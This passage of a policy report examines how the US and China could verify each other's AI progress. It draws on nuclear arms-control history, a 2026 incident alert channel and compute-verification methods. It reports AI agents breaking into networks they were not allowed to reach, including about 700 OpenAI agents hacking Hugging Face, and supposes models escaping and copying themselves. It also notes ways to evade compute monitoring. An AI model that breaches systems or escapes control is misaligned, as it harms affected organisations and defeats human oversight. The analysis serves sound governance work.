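The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to far more intrusive inspections in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. They gave up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, destroying nearly 2,700 by 1991. In 2010 Russia and the United States signed New START, which limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads.

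| | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Short-notice inspections each side could make | 20 a year at first, later 15, then 10 | 18 a year |
| Permanent monitoring | One missile plant in each country, for up to 13 years | None |
| Regular data exchange | Numbers and locations of missiles, every six months | Numbers and locations of missiles, bombers and launchers, every six months |
| Last inspections | 2001 | 2020 |

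Under New START, inspectors answered narrow questions. They could choose a missile at a base and count its warheads, but the host could first cover the warheads to hide their design. The inspectors already knew roughly what they would find, because the host had given them a list that their government could partly check by satellite. By early 2023, the United States and Russia had carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notices about the movement and status of their weapons.

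Both countries also started from similar positions. Each had enough weapons to destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so learning the location of a few more missiles gave neither a decisive advantage. In 1946, by contrast, only one side had bombs, and the other was still trying to build them.

A change of Soviet leader helped too. Perkovich recalls in *No Losers* that when President Reagan proposed eliminating these missiles in 1981, one motive was to win support in Congress for new weapons. Six years later, Mikhail Gorbachev's government surprised Washington by agreeing. A proposal can therefore have some value even if the government making it doesn't expect a rival to accept, because it is available if the rival changes its mind.

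Neither treaty lasted. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. The treaty's inspections had ended as planned in 2001, so the violation is little evidence of how well the inspections worked. Perkovich suggests that Russia may have come to see the bargain as unfair. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that the treaty bound only two countries and left others, such as China, free to build the same missiles.

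New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia refused to restart them, saying that Western travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in the United States. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, objecting that the Americans wanted to visit Russian nuclear bases while helping Ukraine to attack them. Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian long-range bomber base two months earlier, so the old fear that inspections would help an enemy find targets now seemed realistic. Russia said it would still respect the limits on warheads, but the United States could not check this on site.

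New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump called instead for a new and better treaty. Each country then had to rely mainly on its own satellites and spies. A 1988 agreement to give notice of long-range missile launches remained in force, but it did not limit the number of weapons or let either side count them.

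### Six obstacles, and what got past them

The reasons for refusal differ in how easily states have overcome them:

| Obstacle | Where it mattered most | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of espionage | Open Skies in 1955, the test ban, New START after 2022 | Satellites that had already exposed the secret, and limits on what inspectors could see |
| Unequal starting positions | Atomic energy in 1946 | Rough equality by the 1980s |
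| Sequence | Atomic energy in 1946 | Matching steps taken at the same time |
| Sovereignty | Baruch's plan for an agency with no veto | Two states inspecting each other, with no authority above them |
| Commercial secrets | The biological weapons protocol | Inspecting a few military sites instead of a whole industry |
| Domestic opponents | The US Atomic Energy Act, both test bans | Promises of new weapons or more testing |

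Sovereignty may be the easiest of these to deal with. The missile treaties did not put dangerous technology under international ownership or punish violations automatically. If one side cheated, the other could leave. An AI agreement could work the same way, although the right to leave offers less protection if a violator can gain a decisive lead before anyone notices.

Well-designed inspections can largely protect against espionage and the loss of commercial secrets, as the warhead covers and the restricted aerial cameras show. This protection is harder to arrange for AI because private companies do most of the work, whereas governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, a contrast Zaidi and Dafoe draw. A government can order its air force to admit inspectors, but companies whose methods are worth billions can lobby against the treaty, as the drug industry did.

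Unequal starting positions and sequence are likely to be the hardest problems, since an intelligence explosion would make both worse during the negotiations. The superpowers became equal enough to accept inspections because a country that can certainly retaliate gains little security from another thousand warheads. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau for AI. If there is none, the country that is behind may never feel safe enough to be open, and the leader will always have something to lose by waiting for it to catch up.

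Matching steps are also harder to find in AI. Russia and the United States could each open ten bases, but a country that is behind in AI might mainly want to hide how far behind it is, while the leader might mainly want to hide the method that put it ahead. Wallace's complaint would apply again if the follower had to declare all its data centres before the leader gave up anything.

Domestic opposition can then block whatever the two governments agree on. Gallagher describes a trap in which the only agreements with enough support at home are ones other states cannot accept. In a recent example from Perkovich, American governments have urged China to join nuclear talks on terms that they knew it would refuse but that helped win money in Washington for new weapons.

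## Incident alerts and talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other of serious incidents involving AI. Such alerts are the least demanding form of transparency, because neither state has to admit inspectors or disclose its research progress. The two governments have not publicly agreed on what counts as a serious incident, and an alert would reveal little about whether either country was gaining a lead in AI.

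### How an alert works

Suppose a Chinese company is testing AI agents that break out of the test network and into the computers of American hospitals. American officials can trace the intrusion to China but cannot tell whether anyone ordered it. An alert is meant to keep one country from mistaking a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, a danger that a Tsinghua University scholar warns of in a quote in the newsletter aisafetychina.

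Smaller incidents of this kind have already happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In July about 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

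To send a useful alert, officials need to know beforehand what triggers one. The threshold has to be low enough that the warning arrives before the damage, but not so low that real emergencies get lost among minor faults. A duty officer also has to be able to judge within an hour whether it has been met, so "An AI system has entered a network in the other country without permission" would work better than "a serious incident".

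Each government then needs an office that is always open and authorized to speak for it. In the hospital case, the Chinese office would report what the agents were doing, that nobody had ordered it, which of their connections to block, and when to expect an update. The American office would confirm receipt, pass the details to the hospitals, and ask its leaders not to retaliate while it checked the report. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, said in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) that contact points, classes of incident and emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis.

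The receiver also has to believe the alert, since an attacker could pretend that its attack was an accident. Suppose China reports every accident, and American officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that the intrusion is deliberate. If every deliberate attacker would also claim an accident, the estimate stays at 30 per cent after the alert. If half of attackers would, it falls to 18 per cent. Practical help is much more reassuring than a denial because fewer attackers would offer it. If the alert also explains how to shut the agents down, which perhaps one attacker in ten would reveal, the estimate falls to 4 per cent.

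Once a channel exists, an incident without an alert looks more suspicious. Suppose China reports only 60 per cent of accidents because its companies do not tell it about the rest. If no alert arrives, the chance that an incident was a deliberate attack rises from 30 to 49 per cent, though about half of these unreported incidents are still accidents. Lim and Kok say the American proposal has a gap because it leaves out companies. To close this gap, each government would have to make its own companies report incidents quickly.

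### What the superpowers built during the Cold War

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took so long to send, decode and translate that Khrushchev broadcast his final terms on the radio. The two governments set up a direct link, the hotline, the following year. It used a pair of teleprinters rather than a telephone because written messages are harder to misunderstand. In the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to explain that American aircraft heading for the eastern Mediterranean were going to help a damaged American ship.

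The hotline let leaders talk but did not oblige them to. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They also had to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create such a risk. Each country promised to try to disarm or destroy any of its weapons involved in an accident, and to give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond its own territory towards the other.

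In 1987, the two governments agreed to create the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry. The centres added permanent staff and standard message formats. They mostly handled routine notices, first about missile launches and later about weapons covered by treaties, while the hotline remained available to leaders in a crisis.

A government that has agreed to report accidents may still not want to. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for more than two days, until after Swedish instruments detected the radiation. An AI accident inside a laboratory gives off no radiation, so a government could hide it for much longer.

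### The 2026 agreement

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China took place in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed when the American government changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes the lapse mainly to how the channel was staffed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that more than two years passed without another meeting. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks.

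On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges during the trade talks "candid, in-depth and constructive".

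After Xi visited Washington later that week, both governments published short statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text described a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", an exchange "in November 2026" and a channel for "AI incidents".

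President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not just superintelligence as researchers define it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 羊城派. The two accounts probably refer to the same channel, but the negotiators still have to define an incident without a shared name for the technology.

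The governments also see the dialogue differently. A journalist asked Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, whether China, which had favoured broad international rules for AI, was now adopting the narrower American approach of safety talks and warnings. Guo welcomed talks with the United States but said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Trump said during the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

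*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also said they were setting up a direct way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. China's public summary of the September agreement had not listed the work on testing.

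A week later, EconoTimes still found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what they would have to report, or what should happen after an alert. Economic officials from both countries had led the September talks, but a warning about escaped agents would have to reach people who handle hacking and military emergencies. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, but China's one-page statement on the summit gave few details. It is unclear which of the two channels would handle an AI incident that looked like a military attack.

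### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The promise would also be very hard to verify, because a strike that a person approved looks the same from outside as one that software chose.

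A brief item by the news aggregator BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), adds that the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it.

It is less clear whether officials held the promised session of the AI dialogue. The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne mentions no separate session, exchange of testing methods or opening of the alert channel, though officials may have met without publicity. Public evidence shows that the two countries agreed to create the channel, but not that it is operating. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

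The two countries kept competing during the talks. The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China had proposed its own controls on AI exports in October. Bessent also said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Neither government seems to regard the alert channel as a reason to slow down.

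### Britain's proposal for a wider agreement

Britain wants many more countries to disclose incidents. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

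The wording on risks could matter more than the wording on incidents, because a government might have to disclose the risk if a laboratory's AI suddenly began to improve itself, even if there had been no accident. Independent checks could help other countries judge whether the disclosure was complete. However, Britain has only just made the proposal, and G20 declarations are not legally binding. The United States and China are both members of the G20, and neither has yet said publicly what it would report to the other, even in private.

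### What an alert reveals about progress

An incident alert is a report of something going wrong, whereas an intelligence explosion could begin with research going unusually well. The most important advances might therefore trigger no message:

| Event inside one country | Would it trigger an alert? | What a rival would learn about progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents break into a foreign network | Probably | That the agents can carry out such an attack |
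| A model escapes and copies itself to other computers | Probably, if the government is willing to admit it | That the model can escape, and that its developer has lost control |
| A new method halves the compute needed for training | No | Nothing |
| AI takes over nearly all the research at a company | No | Nothing |

A warning would be most valuable in the second case, but a government would also be most reluctant to send one. The alert would reveal both an advanced capability and a security weakness, and a frightened rival might attack the developer's data centres. The government could leave out the details, but the rival might then be unable to find the escaped copies, or might not believe that the escape was an accident.

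Counting alerts would not help much either. If a country doubles the research its AI does while better containment halves the rate of accidents, it sends as many alerts as before. A country that is falling behind might send more alerts than the leading country, because it has more reason to neglect safety.

The talks may reveal more than the alerts. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China can learn about the United States in the same way, and each government can limit what it reveals by sending people who know little about its best models. Exchanging test scores would be more informative, but Bessent spoke only of exchanging best practices for testing, which show how a country measures its models but not how capable they are.

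### Whether alerts could lead to something stronger

The best argument for the channel is that the two governments could later use it for other messages. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers began with a few kinds of notice and later carried thousands of reports about missiles and bombers under new treaties. An AI office that already had trained staff and a secure link could also exchange the locations of data centres, or reports of signs of an advance. Common tests would help too, because a report that a model has passed a certain level means little unless both countries measure that level the same way.

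An alert channel depends on people using it before they need it. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends that the two governments make a habit of talking. Regular drills would help, such as a monthly exercise in which one side reports an invented incident and the other has an hour to reply. Drills would also expose disagreements about what to report before a real incident occurs.

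Godek and Elmgren find in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that such contacts last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something useful from them. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. But China cancelled those meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. The interruption lasted about 20 months, and Chan and colleagues calculate that fully automated research could make AI progress ten times as fast within 17 months.

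## What signs of an intelligence explosion another state could see

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is inside the companies that do the research. A foreign government can photograph their data centres and test the products they release, but neither reveals much about how fast the research is going. In 2026 the strongest estimate of the speed-up came from outside evaluators to whom Anthropic had given inside access, and Anthropic kept most of their key evidence secret.

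The main signs are listed here roughly from the easiest for a rival to see to the hardest:

| Sign | What it measures | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and electric power | How much computing a country could do | Other governments, through satellites and trade records |
| Public test results | What released models can do | Everyone |
| Training runs above a compute threshold | How many very large models a country is training | The company, and anyone who monitors its chips |
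| Test results of unreleased models | What the best models can do | The company |
| Prediction loss | How well a model has learned from its training text | The company |
| Research speed-up | How much faster AI makes the research itself | The company, and any evaluators it lets in |

### Chips, power and large training runs

Other governments can usually find a large data centre and estimate its size from outside. Daley calls a large training run "a reasonably visible industrial event", and such a run can leave evidence before the model is finished. Chips and power limit how many copies of a model a country can run as researchers.

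However, research can speed up without any unusual growth in compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators who studied Anthropic were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain its faster progress. A rival that had tracked Anthropic's training compute perfectly could have missed the speedup. Chip counts can also cause false alarms, since data centres built for customers look the same from outside as those built for research.

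Governments could learn more by making companies declare every training run above a set amount of compute. Barnett's plan for halting AI development relies on a high threshold, which few companies would reach. But better methods reduce the compute that a given ability requires, so runs below the threshold could eventually produce abilities that once required runs above it.

Suppose that training a model able to automate AI research now takes 100 times the compute threshold for declaring a training run. At the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, the compute needed falls to a third each year, and a company could train such a model without declaring it after about four years. At the high end, it falls to a sixtieth each year, and the wait would be less than 14 months. If AI doubled the pace at which methods improve, these times would halve. Barnett also warns that a company might split one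 large run among several clusters that are each too small to count.

The threshold also doesn't count the compute that companies spend on running models. A model trained before an agreement can become more capable afterwards, without a new training run, if its owner lets it work longer on each problem. This matters especially in an intelligence explosion, where much of the research would come from running many copies of an existing model. Barnett notes that if running models in dangerous ways takes a lot of compute, it may only be possible in large data centres that governments already watch. But inspectors there would have to tell research from ordinary use by customers, which is harder than measuring the size of a training run.

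### Public test results and unreleased models

Anyone can test a released model, and the Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. But once models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, a much better model scores only slightly higher, so faster progress can look like a slowdown. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, found that public models were quickly getting better at skills used in AI research, and that these skills were getting harder to measure.

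Public scores also leave out the models that companies use internally. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one could argue from Anthropic's public models alone that its progress jumped once, with its Mythos model, and then continued at the old pace, but scores for its unreleased models make that hard to believe. A jump could still be part of the explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted well.

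A country that wanted to hide an intelligence explosion could stop releasing its best models. To other states, its AI progress might then seem to have stalled. They could still detect the secret models through what those models achieve. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, Cunningham and Rush (2026) looked for signs of AI in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Such records can reveal a hidden model only if its owner publishes or uses the model's discoveries.

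### Prediction loss

Most of a language model's early training, called pretraining, consists of learning to predict the next token in a text. Researchers can test the result on text that the model has not seen. If the model gives the correct tokens the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, its loss is

$L = -\dfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 60 per cent has a loss of 0.51. The loss can keep improving long after a model has become good at the task, unlike a test score.

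In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. With natural logarithms, as in the examples above, the typical probability that a model gives the correct token rose by about 2 per cent a year before the break and 17 per cent a year after it.

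This does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. Two broad capability indexes show no similar break. METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use a longer answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The break may also have little to do with AI doing research. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the steep fall will end once OpenAI has caught up. Ord suspects that the graph's shape could come from how OpenAI took the measurements, and OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small.

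Models can also improve without much change in loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they were almost three years apart. During that time OpenAI improved its models mainly through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability scale and GPT-4o scored 127. A government that tracked only loss would have missed one of the largest advances of those years.

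OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to set shared limits based on loss, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. But he also warned that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because each splits text into tokens differently and trains on different data. For now, a rival would learn more from how one company's loss changes than from comparing two companies' losses.

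Pachocki admitted that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. The figures do not show how OpenAI achieved the improvement, so a similar exchange between governments would be mostly transparency rather than knowledge sharing. But a rival can infer from a steep fall that large gains in pretraining are still possible, which may encourage it to look for them.

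### Measuring the speed-up itself

METR made the most direct estimate so far in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal records of test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

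METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's public case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

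The writer nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance caused Anthropic's speedup (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length, and the AI agents of that time were too weak to have done much of the research. Anthropic may have made the same change later. The objection is serious because progress would not keep accelerating after a one-time gain from a new training method. METR says it had further reasons for crediting AI, but Anthropic removed them from the published report.

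If AI is the cause, a modest speedup in overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Suppose better methods and more compute used to contribute equally to progress. If compute grows as before, methods have to improve about three times as fast to double the overall rate. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the rate of improvement takes nine times as much labour.

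Cotra's range is four to nine times, or perhaps ten once she allows for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. These figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that work inside a company could change a great deal before its models' scores do.

Another way to estimate the speed-up is to count what researchers produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa, a METR researcher, argued in July 2026 that this probably meant coding agents alone had more than doubled what individual researchers achieved. Others at METR disagreed. One objection is that when code becomes easier to produce, people use it to try more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

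Counting code also leaves out skill at choosing experiments. If models chose experiments as well as human experts do, poor judgement would not hold automation back. A foreign government could test this skill itself in any model it can use. The results would show what released models could contribute to research, but not how much work a company gives its own models.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

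Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The missing material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of its bottlenecks and forecasts. A competitor could use this to decide which problems to work on and how much improvement to expect from solving them.

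The evidence that would best convince China that American research was accelerating could also help China accelerate its own. METR faced a smaller version of this problem when reporting on Anthropic. It published a conclusion, listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, and asked readers to trust its judgement. This may satisfy much of the American public, but a rival government would have more reason to doubt an American organisation that relied on Anthropic for access, even though it took no payment from the company. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable.

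The wording of a company's public statements also affects what another state can see. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version of the company's report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The public statement may have been accurate, but it didn't tell readers how close the company was to a doubling. An agreement between states would therefore work better if it required them to report an estimate and its range, rather than only whether they had passed a threshold.

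Companies' disclosures to investors can also reveal signs of an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. Cotra notes that early in November the company told prospective investors in its share-sale filing that it might "imminently" meet this threshold. Foreign officials can read such filings as easily as investors can, but a secret government project would not have to file any.

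### What governments could report to each other

Barnett proposes that the United States and China exchange data centre locations and updates on internal models. This would help each government judge whether the other was close to building a catastrophically dangerous system, and it would give them practice at cooperating before they tried to negotiate inspections.

A state could share the locations of its data centers much more easily than updates on its companies' internal AI models, because satellites can already find many of the sites. The updates would reveal more about progress, but a government would first have to get them from the companies. Barnett wants companies to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and wants the law to protect employees who expose false reports. Governments could also interview staff or place permanent inspectors at the companies, as the United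 States does at nuclear power plants.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute. The updates might include these figures too. The share of research performed by AI would be the most useful to a rival watching for an intelligence explosion, especially if both countries counted it the same way. A false report could be worse than none, so each side would also need some way to check the other's figures.

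Barnett does not expect even good reports to identify the moment when AI becomes too dangerous to control. Nobody knows which test score would show that a model could carry on AI research by itself, and governments may recognise the threshold only after crossing it. He therefore recommends starting the exchange early. This is sensible for information that states lose little by sharing, such as data centre locations. But the same uncertainty makes it harder to persuade a government to reveal its best models' abilities before it sees a clear danger.

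### How old the news would be

Suppose two countries exchange reports every quarter, and each report takes a month to prepare and analyse. A report on the situation at the end of March is ready at the end of April, and the next, covering the end of June, is ready at the end of July. Just before the second report is ready, the newest information is four months old. If research is moving at double speed, a country will have made as much progress in those four months as it used to make in eight.

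| Reporting schedule | Greatest age of the newest information | Progress hidden at double speed | Progress hidden at ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every quarter, plus a month of work | 4 months | 8 months | 3 years and 4 months |
| Every month, plus a week of work | About 5 weeks | About 11 weeks | About a year |
| Every week, plus a day of work | 8 days | 16 days | 80 days |

Real delays have been similar even without a foreign government involved. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but was published 16 weeks later, on 5 November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If Anthropic had been progressing twice as fast, it would have made more than seven months of progress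 at its old rate in those 16 weeks.

Observers also need time to tell a real change of pace from one unusually good model. METR dates the break in OpenAI's loss to February 2026, nine months before anyone outside the company could see the figures. Anthropic's faster progress began around October 2025, and METR published its estimate 13 months later. Weekly reports would let outsiders see the figures sooner, but they would also show a rival how often a company trains new models and which attempts improve them.

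## How a state could prove what its computers did without revealing its research

A state could let a rival confirm how much computing a training run used without revealing the model, the data or the training methods. Researchers have worked on designs for this since 2023, but no two governments have adopted one. The verification methods closest to being ready require inspectors inside data centres, while those that would reveal the least still need years of development.

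*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early and detailed design. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The same year, Mauricio Baker studied what AI agreements could learn from nuclear arms control. Shavit draws on Baker's work for the idea that governments could monitor chip factories much as inspectors monitor nuclear fuel production, with cameras constantly filming the most important machines.

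Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run that uses more than a million chip-days, where a chip-day is one advanced chip working for one day. An American company owns 200,000 chips. It declares a run that will use 20,000 of them for 90 days, or 1.8 million chip-days. China wants to know that this is true and that the company is not also training something else. The company wants to keep its methods secret. The check could have six steps:

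| Step | What the company provides | What China learns | What stays hidden | How ready the method is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A list of its chips and their locations | How many chips it has | What the chips do | Usable now, with inspectors |
| Confirming sites | Addresses and power records | The rough size of each site | What happens inside | Usable now |
| Records of use | Short codes that fix the contents of its records | That records exist and cannot change later | The model, data and methods | Partly built |
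| Checking the records | Samples of the records, on an isolated computer | Whether the declaration is true | The rest of the records | Experimental |
| Limited inspections | Chips that inspectors pick at random | Whether anyone has tampered with them | The contents of their memory | Usable soon |
| Disputes | Explanations, then more access | Whether a mismatch was an honest fault | Less as the dispute goes on | Not yet agreed |

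### Counting the chips and confirming the sites

China cannot rely on the company's own list of chips, so the list has to match what the factories made. In 2023 Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories that could make efficient training chips. An international body could count the chips as they leave these factories and record each later sale in a shared directory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to the chemical weapons treaty's controls on the ingredients of poison gas.

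*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to confirm where chips are. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Less intrusively, each chip could answer a coded message from servers in known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. China would learn only the chip's rough location. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else, so chips would probably need better protection first.

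Satellite pictures and power records help confirm the size of each site. If a chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, 20,000 chips need about 30 megawatts, so a state that reports 20,000 chips at a site drawing 60 megawatts would need to explain the difference.

A list of data centres could also help an enemy choose targets. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

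### Records that nobody can change later

In Shavit's design, each chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory, at moments the company cannot predict. The company keeps the copy and gives China a commitment, a short code that fixes what the copy contains without revealing it.

The code is produced by a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length. Even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different string. With the widely used function SHA-256, "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that gives the same string.

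Suppose the company's record reads "20,000 chips, 90 days". The company sends China the hash of this record on the day the run ends. If it later claims the run lasted 60 days, the hash of the changed record will not match the one China has.

A record this short is easy to guess, however. China could hash all 36.5 million combinations of up to 100,000 chips and up to 365 days and see which one matches. The company therefore adds a long random number to the record before hashing it, and reveals the number only when it opens the record. Copies of a model do not have this problem, because each contains millions or billions of numbers.

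China also has to be sure that the company has not replaced the software that saves the copies. Many chips can already be set to start only with software their maker has approved. Some also offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot test of an Anthropic model. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could still break current versions.

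### Rerunning a small part of the work

A commitment proves that a record has not changed, but the record could have been false from the start. To test it, a checker repeats some of the training. The company keeps a full transcript, with the training data in order, the settings, and saved versions of the model at regular intervals. The checker picks two neighbouring versions at random, trains the earlier one on the same data, and compares the result with the later one. The record passes if

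$\lVert W_{i+k}-W'_{i+k}\rVert < \varepsilon$

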